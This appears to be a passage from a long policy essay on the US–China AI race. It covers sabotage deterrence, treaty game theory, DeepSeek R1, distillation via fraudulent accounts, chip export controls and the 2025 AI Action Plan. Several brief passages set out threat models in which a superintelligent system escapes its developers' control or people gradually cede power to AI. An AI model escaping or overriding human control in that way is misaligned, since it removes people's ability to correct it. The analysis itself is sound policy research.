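The main doubt is whether a government would attack a nuclear power over a technology that doesn't exist yet. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that bombing a data centre would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country for doing apparently harmless research. These doubts have some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear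 programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries became nuclear powers.

But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to most of the uranium being in Berlin in 1960.

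Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that MAIM would remain stable. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could then fire them at a building because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Destroying data centres also wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so sabotage would probably delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

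If governments are unwilling to attack, Aschenbrenner's plan looks more feasible, because China would let America keep its lead. But the threat of sabotage would then do little to discourage a race. Perhaps the most dangerous possibility is that a government ignores its rival's project for years and panics when the results appear.

### Would the leader stop?

Even if nobody attacks, the leader has to use its lead well. Katzke and Futerman share Scott Alexander's worry that growth fast enough to give a decisive advantage would leave little time for safety. They add that if a system that could defeat every army escaped, the country that built it would be as helpless as everyone else. They take no position on how likely this is, but think it is much more likely if the premises behind the race are true.

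Other supporters of racing accept that the winner would still be in danger. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, calls for the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avert the existential risks that would remain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of testing for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if the developer won't stop when a test goes badly. Racing also leaves less time for other research. If it makes development twice as fast, each generation of AI becomes obsolete in half the time, and alignment researchers have half as long to study it or get help from it. This is a good answer to the argument that they need more capable systems, because racing would give them those systems sooner but leave less time with each one.

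Aligned AI would not solve everything either. Their list of dangers also includes dictators who misuse obedient AI and people who gradually hand over so much power to AI that they can't take it back. Preventing these would require new laws and international agreements, and AI can speed up politics only so much.

Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a large enough lead can slow down. But its leaders would have to know how large the lead was. They would also have to be willing to let China catch up a little every month, after spending years justifying the project by the danger of China catching up.

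Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times the highest chance of that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept, which was three in a million.

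Rendall and colleagues complain that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed the forecasts in "Situational Awareness" and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the government to tighten security as AI improved, but it loosened some export controls instead. Rendall and colleagues note that it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the government eventually making a difficult sacrifice, and so far it hasn't consistently taken much easier steps, though this doesn't show that a future government would waste its lead.

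### Who would control the winning AI?

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance as long as America remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat any opposition at home, so the few people in control of it might be able to seize power. Those people could be company executives, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A race makes this danger worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, which would give Congress, the courts and the public little opportunity to limit it.

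Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" of the US Constitution. But the Framers protected liberty by dividing power, and his own description of robot soldiers that obey a single leader shows how superintelligence might undo that division.

Amodei took this danger more seriously in a later essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026) discussed in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. He still wanted to arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits", as quoted in City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?*. He also listed AI companies, including by implication his own, among the possible threats. (He changed his position on speed later in 2026.)

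A supporter of racing can reply that if America wins, dictatorship is only a possibility, whereas China already has one-party rule. This is a fair reason to prefer an American win, but the possibility of dictatorship still makes that win less valuable, and therefore worth less risk.

### A treaty or a lead

Aschenbrenner's strongest objection to a treaty is that it would be too easy to break. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would have gained it little. If both had given up all their weapons, even a few secret bombs could have given one of them an enormous advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a secret project that got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a race for dominance, also reject a voluntary moratorium. They point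 out that armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and that nobody could verify compliance.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty is more realistic than this because neither side would want to break it. In their view, America and China are in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by adjusting the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the added danger, and they lower the payoff for racing alone, because being first may not bring dominance. They raise the payoff when both hold back, because cooperation has its own benefits.

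The bottom row of this table shows how confident you would have to be that your rival will hold back before it made sense for you to do so:

| Your payoff if | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, at first | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Only you race | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
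| Confidence needed | 11% | No amount is enough | 33% |

For example, if your rival holds back with probability *q*, then under the final payoffs you can expect 5*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better when *q* is more than a third.

These percentages are only illustrations, since the payoffs are meant to rank the outcomes, not to show exactly how much better one is than another. But they help explain why Katzke and Futerman say inspections don't have to be perfect. The worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust each needs. Aschenbrenner would presumably dispute the payoff for racing alone, which he thinks could bring both safety and a decisive advantage.

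Inspections also have to avoid revealing too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on political science research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology, and when the weapon isn't part of the wider economy. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that they learn other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions.

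That looks doubtful now. The companies with the strongest AI models sell them to the public, and Hendrycks and colleagues were already describing corporate efforts to build superintelligence as "AI Manhattan Projects" in 2025. A treaty might therefore have to restrict the world's most valuable commercial software, not just a separate military programme. Better algorithms could also make smaller data centres sufficient, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, and so do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. But inspectors will know where to look while the strongest models still need enormous data centres.

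Dung also contributed to a later paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), which uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Is the extra danger worth it?

An invented example shows how the dangers compare. Score a win for our side as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a win for the rival as *v*. If we hold back, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and otherwise we have a 50 percent chance of winning. If we race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 percent, but if we avoid one, our chance of winning is 80 percent. The average scores are:

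Holding back: 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) = 0.45 + 0.45*v*

Racing: 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.56 + 0.14*v*

Racing is better if 0.11 is greater than 0.31*v*, which means *v* is below about 0.35. We should race only if we think a future led by our rival would be worth less than about a third as much as one led by us. Someone who considers a permanent dictatorship almost as bad as extinction would race, but someone who expects most people to live reasonably good lives whichever country wins would not.

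Katzke and Futerman give an example in which *v* is zero, because a government that cares only about its own survival sees no difference between Chinese dominance and extinction. America thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its superintelligence will escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. So America goes ahead, even though this endangers all of humanity. But with the same numbers, an agreement would only have to cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10 percent for America to prefer holding back.

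The example with *v* leaves out war, dictatorship at home, the rival's response and the possibility of using a lead to improve safety. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much these matter:

| Change to the example | Racing is better if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.35 |
| Racing also brings a 10% chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe | 0.17 |
| A win by racing is worth only 0.8, because it endangers democracy at home | About 0 |
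| The rival races because we do, so our chance of winning stays at 50% | −1 |
| Our lead lets us reduce the risk of catastrophe from racing back to 10% | 1 |

A negative value means the rival's win would have to be worse than a catastrophe. At −1, the rival's win would have to be as far below a catastrophe as our own win is above one. In the last row, racing is better whenever we prefer our own win to the rival's. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on assumptions like those in that row, but his critics think the other changes are more realistic.

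The result also depends on what the rival would do if we held back. If it would race anyway, holding back might leave us with a 20 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 50 and 30 percent if we raced too. With those numbers, racing is better if *v* is below about 0.66, so someone who thought a rival's win was more than half as good as ours might still decide to race.

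Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because America's decisions affect China's and because they saw little sign in 2025 that either government was racing to AGI.

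## DeepSeek and the question whether China is racing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model about as good as OpenAI's best public one, and many Americans took this as proof that China was racing them to AGI. DeepSeek had grown out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek published its own and let anyone download R1.

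### What R1 cost and what people made of it

DeepSeek started from V3, an ordinary language model it had released the month before, and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training made it more likely to reason as it had in the attempts that scored above the group's average. An early version trained only in this way, without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. DeepSeek added worked examples for the final version, partly because the early version's output mixed languages and was hard to read.

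DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported these scores:

| Test | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |

The price attracted even more attention than the scores. According to DeepSeek, training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In a later paper in Nature, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at only $294,000. But the $5.6 million covers a single training run. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek itself pointed out, as well as salaries and the price of buying the chips, so catching up with OpenAI cost much more.

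On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Investors feared that if good AI needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. They were wrong. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts American technology firms' planned spending on AI at more than $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027.

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and said the United States had to be "laser-focused" on winning. Nury Turkel of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, blamed loopholes in American export controls and warned that the country could lose its edge.

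Sceptics about the race concluded instead that OpenAI's secret had protected its lead for only four months. Both sides could be right, because a race may be close when nobody can hold a lead for long. But the sceptics' conclusion weakens the case for racing, since a four-month lead does not justify much risk.

In an essay that January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost one would expect given how fast prices were falling. He thought export controls now mattered more than ever, because once AI could speed up its own development, a "temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This is a prediction about later systems, so R1 can't refute it, but R1 does show that a company can't rely on secrecy to keep its lead until AI reaches that point.

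### China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who thinks the real race is between American companies, gave his fullest argument in a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he sees little evidence that China is trying to win this one. He finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, so his argument is mainly about what China is doing rather than whether winning would matter.

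Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in a 2025 essay for The Wire China that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that most of their influential advisers doubted it was close. The government was helping companies get data and computing power so that AI would spread through the economy and make it less dependent on cheap exports. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The Communist Party's 2024 resolution on reform also proposed a system for overseeing AI safety.

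The government's main AI policy since then fits this description. In 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI+" plan for using AI in factories, hospitals, transport and government. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that the plan's targets are for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by around the end of the decade, but finds these targets too vague to measure. The newsletter High Capacity points out that neither the plan nor Xi Jinping's 2025 remarks on AI to the party's Politburo directly refer to AGI. Some Chinese documents contain the phrase that people translate as AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious.

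Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and in September 2025 he said it was only a step towards superintelligence. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu, told his staff in July 2026 that they were still pursuing AGI, and Rhodium Group says DeepSeek has the same mission. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a conference called AGI-Next. The speakers included leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

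Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition is close to OpenAI's, which is based on the ability to do most economically valuable work. The two countries differ more in what people expect to happen after AGI, because many Americans think it would quickly lead to superintelligence and dominance.

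The strongest official evidence of a race is China's 2017 national plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That goal plainly shows a desire to lead, but the plan's headline target was a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, and any number of countries can have a large AI industry at once.

The same plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their work on AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melcher and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 AI contracts from Chinese military procurement records and estimated that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software to analyse intelligence or predict when equipment would fail. These could be dangerous in a war over Taiwan, but making them doesn't require AGI.

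The consultant Paul Triolo goes further in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, saying that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That is probably too strong, since an unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. American AI companies also work for the Pentagon, so such help would show that China wants military AI, but not that it is racing to AGI.

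Chinese state media reject the race metaphor, for example in Paraná's article for Beijing Review, and officials prefer to talk about AI that benefits everyone. They have an obvious interest in saying so, because America has less reason to withhold chips if there is no race, and a country that is behind gains when the leader relaxes. Their denials therefore deserve the same suspicion as warnings about China from American companies that want lighter regulation. Instructions to China's own officials, such as the AI+ plan, are better evidence of whether China is racing. They cannot rule out a secret programme, but a large one would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

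China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also seems an odd choice for a government that hopes to win by keeping a decisive lead to itself. Xi committed himself to open source in July 2026, in his biggest speech on AI so far, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. But this policy suits a country that is slightly behind, because it wins foreign users and weakens the leader's business. A better test would be whether China still gave away its best models after taking the lead.

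Some Chinese companies may be racing to AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense, with getting there first as their main goal, but the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government is not. The distinction may not last. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society, and investors expect the government to support it. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing", and they warned that it might start if enough people insisted that a race was under way. (Whether it would stop if America did is a separate question.)

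### Learning from the leader's answers

Whether or not Chinese companies are trying to lead in AI, they are certainly trying to stay close to the leaders. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Learning from a good solution is easier than discovering one, especially if the outputs include the stronger model's reasoning.

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers took a much smaller model made by Alibaba and trained it by trial and error, as they had trained R1. It scored 47 percent on the AIME. When they trained the same model on R1's written answers instead, it scored 72.6 percent.

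In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek after R1 came out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

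Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* gave far larger numbers. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic thought this was a single operation because all of them used the same fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's work. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same, and Anthropic counted over 12 million exchanges from it in two weeks.

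Anthropic sells competing models and has long wanted tighter controls on China, so it is not neutral. But three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies that week. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies called distillation a core part of several companies' strategy and said it had narrowed the gap with American models.

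China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless, but its statement, translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), mostly defends distillation as a normal practice. The ministry says that American developers have distilled Chinese models too, and accuses Washington of a double standard.

Large-scale distillation shows how much Chinese companies want strong models, but it is a better strategy for following than for overtaking. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that because the Chinese distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us". "Never" is too strong, since a company can start with distillation and then improve the model by its own methods. But if Bessent is even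 roughly right, the US has little reason to fear losing. In June his cabinet colleague Doug Burgum had said that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). In another clip on the same programme, Bessent described China as "trailing substantially".

Distillation also weakens the premise that hurrying makes a country more likely to stay first, because every improvement in the leader's model gives its competitors a better model to distill. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares this to a rubber band, with open models catching up to the best ones within months. A company can widen the gap by hiding its model's reasoning or by keeping the model to itself, but even that has limits if it wants customers. Anthropic's September report mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its strongest class of models.

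### How far behind is China?

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with the gap varying between four and 14 months.

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. Arena turns their choices into ratings like those in chess. If the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one has 1,460, the American model is 2.7 percent ahead. The usual formula gives its chance of winning a comparison as

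1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) = 0.56.

Visitors to Arena prefer the American model's answer 56 times out of 100. The percentage gap between the two models' ratings has little meaning, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the gap would be nearly 9 percent, even though neither model had changed. Visitors may also be unable to tell which answer is better when both look good, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the strongest models.

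Epoch AI measures how long a Chinese model takes to reach a level that an American model has already reached. If the best rating rises by 40 points every seven months, a gap of 40 points equals a lag of seven months. If progress speeds up, China could stay seven months behind while the gap in ability grew. The lag in time is therefore the better measure of how quickly a rival catches up, while the gap in ability matters more for what the leader can do in the meantime.

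Other estimates are lower. The article in The Cipher Brief says that America's lead has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, but doesn't explain how the lead was measured. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so the public rankings understated the American lead when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Distillation may make Chinese models look better than they are if they learn to answer common test questions without becoming equally good at unfamiliar work.

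### Chips and export controls

The gap in computing power is much larger. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that production of American AI chips in 2026 would be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300s, between 43 and 111 times Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. China's real disadvantage is smaller, because its companies buy some American chips, smuggle others and rent computing power abroad.

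CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the main measure of the contest. An obvious objection is that DeepSeek matched a richer competitor with R1 by using its chips cleverly. But chips matter after training too. If AI systems start doing most AI research, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, even if its model is equally good. This gives Amodei's prediction some support, because chip factories can't be copied in minutes the way open-weight models can.

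The United States has tried to preserve its advantage in chips since October 2022, though not consistently:

| Date | American policy on chips for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits, which now cover the H800 that Nvidia had designed for China |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to replace it |
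| July 2025 | Says it will allow H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Says it will allow sales of the more powerful H200, with conditions |

Triolo traces this policy to two ideas. One came from AI safety researchers, who reasoned that controlling the scarce chips needed to train powerful models might prevent misuse. The other was a belief in Washington that America could slow China by denying it technologies that few other countries could supply. He thinks the policy has been a damaging mistake. American chipmakers lost sales, and China restricted exports of minerals that Western factories need and worked harder to make its own chips. If AGI seemed close, China might even act against Taiwan, where the best American chips are made.

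Triolo sees DeepSeek as evidence that the controls failed, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument. But R1 is a poor test of the controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, so the controls had hardly begun to work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Rhodium Group finds that leading Chinese developers still name computing power as a central constraint. The controls have probably slowed China's companies, but those companies have stayed within months of the leaders.

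Whether restricting chip sales to China is worthwhile depends on how AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if AI is becoming an ordinary commodity, there is less reason for restrictions. It adds that Zhipu's GLM-5 writes code about as well as American models and relies entirely on Chinese chips. By the same reasoning, someone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should find the recent sales alarming. Rendall and colleagues take these sales as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing either.

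### Inventing AI or using it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that nations grow powerful by using important technologies widely, whether or not they invented them. He therefore thinks that much of the argument over who has the best model is misdirected. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through its industries, and it became the bigger power. By the 1980s Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States did better at using computers throughout its economy, partly because its universities taught so many people to program. This suggests that even a successful Fifth Generation project would not have made Japan dominant.

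A country with a slightly older AI model can gain more than the country with the best one if it uses AI for more of its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has the best model, which makes work 12 percent more productive, but uses it for only a fifth of its work. Its economy gains 2.4 percent. Another country has a slightly older model that adds only 10 percent, but it uses the model for half of its work and gains 5 percent.

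The article in The Cipher Brief applies this argument to China and concludes that China is probably ahead in what matters most, putting AI to use. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. The article says that the winner in military affairs may also be whoever puts AI into service fastest, and that the Pentagon can take over a year to approve a model.

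Yet none of these figures measures how much work AI does in either economy. People may not use what they download, and most industrial robots don't need a language model. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them. The AI+ plan may be an attempt to correct that weakness, in which case its ambitious targets are weak evidence that China has succeeded.

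Ding's examples also come from technologies that took decades to spread. Späth accepts that most countries can do well with models that others have built, but he thinks having the best model is decisive for the United States and China. He would be right if AI soon automated AI research, because the most important use of AI would then happen inside a few laboratories. Otherwise, Ding's account fits the history better.

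It also gives an unusual view of the Chinese models that American companies have adopted. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on a model from Moonshot. Rhodium Group reports that because the strongest American models are expensive, companies are giving more of their work to cheap open-weight models, which are easy to adapt, and saving the strongest for the most complex tasks.

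On Ding's theory, an American firm that gets more work done with a Chinese model adds to American power. A firm that runs the model on its own computers also depends less on China than one that uses a Chinese online service, because nobody else can switch the model off. American models looked less dependable in June 2026, when US export controls suddenly cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5. Rhodium Group says this made open-weight models more attractive. A downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws, and a firm that builds its products around it may come to rely on China for the next version. Rhodium Group also sees a need for American open models that can compete with the Chinese ones, which could give companies similar savings without making them depend on China.

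## The US AI Action Plan of 2025 and the political uses of the race

Six months after DeepSeek released R1, the Trump administration made winning the race official policy. The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It adds that the country with the biggest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. The signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser.

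### What the race justifies

The plan has 30 groups of measures, and the officials connect many of them to rivalry with other countries:

| Measure | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and limit some AI funding for states with strict laws | American companies need freedom from red tape to stay ahead |
| Speed up permits for data centres and expand the electricity supply | China has built up its grid quickly, while American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s |
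| Support open-weight models | They could become global standards |
| Use more AI in the armed forces | America must keep its military preeminence |
| Export packages of American chips, models and software | Allies would otherwise turn to rivals |
| Enforce chip export controls more strictly | Computing power brings economic and military strength |

Other measures in the AI Action Plan have little to do with China. They include helping courts deal with faked evidence, retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, and deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

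The plan combines deregulation with some safety measures. It would require any institution with federal research money to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also recommends government tests of whether frontier models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Supporters mostly praised the deregulation. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* welcomed it as a move away from the Biden administration's "fear-based, over-regulatory vision".

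### What the plan argues and what it assumes

The plan gives more attention to speed than to the other four premises in the case for racing. Its argument is fairly convincing on electricity, since data centres need a lot of it and slow permits delay construction. The argument is weaker on regulation, because the plan describes Biden's executive order on AI as the beginning of an onerous regime but doesn't name a model or product that the order delayed.

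They say much less about the prize. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. This is a contest for market share, which is very different from Aschenbrenner's race for a decisive strategic advantage. Several countries can sell AI at once, and a country that sells less this year can sell more the next. The best reason to expect a lasting prize is that customers who build on American chips and the software written for them may find it expensive to switch. That could be true of chips, but American companies have shown that they can easily switch to Chinese models.

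The officials mention Chinese censorship and surveillance but don't describe what would happen if China won. They also assume that China is racing, without presenting evidence. The plan calls for intelligence agencies to gather information on foreign frontier projects and for government testers to assess the state of international competition. This doesn't prove that the officials lacked evidence, since any government would want to keep such information up to date.

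The AI Action Plan offers no argument for the risk premise. It admits that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes research on the problem but doesn't consider whether hurrying might make it worse, or how large a danger would justify going more slowly.

### How the story reached Washington

Several researchers think the premises needed so little defence by 2025 because technology companies had spent years promoting them. "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the industry used the race with China to argue for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the four, covers much of the same history.

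In 2017, China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. Senators were considering new rules for companies like his. Zuckerberg, who had jogged through Tiananmen Square two years earlier to try to win over the Chinese government, warned that if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

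The National Security Commission on AI gave official backing to the idea of an AI race in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and equipment the next year. Some of the officials who designed those controls had worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that had counted how often journalists called AI a race.

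After ChatGPT came out, Congress held hearings on how to regulate AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and to competition with other countries, and that several senators then did the same. IBM's witness, for example, asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

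In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI already had a Pentagon contract worth $249 million, and Kratsios, who later signed the Action Plan, had been one of its managing directors.

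When the White House asked for suggestions for the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. This fits a pattern described by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, in which companies first used talk of an arms race to resist regulation and later also used it to ask for government support.

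State law was the biggest target of the race argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow America down in its race with China, and advertisements for the ban warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Companies and investors kept trying. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its stated purposes was to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

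### The signing that Trump called off

On May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials had become worried about hacking after Anthropic announced Mythos. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes a draft under which developers would voluntarily give the government their strongest models between 14 and 90 days before release. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start. Trump explained, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

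The race appears to have stopped a safety measure here, though there are other possible explanations. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pressed Trump to drop the order, according to a Semafor report cited in The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*. They may have persuaded him with the argument about China, or he may have used that argument to explain a favour to powerful allies. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports another possible reason, that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing.

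Trump's reason was weak as an argument about China. The review was voluntary, and a company could keep developing its next model while officials tested the finished one. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, so even if 90 days of testing had meant 90 days of lost progress, the delay would have been less than half of that gap.

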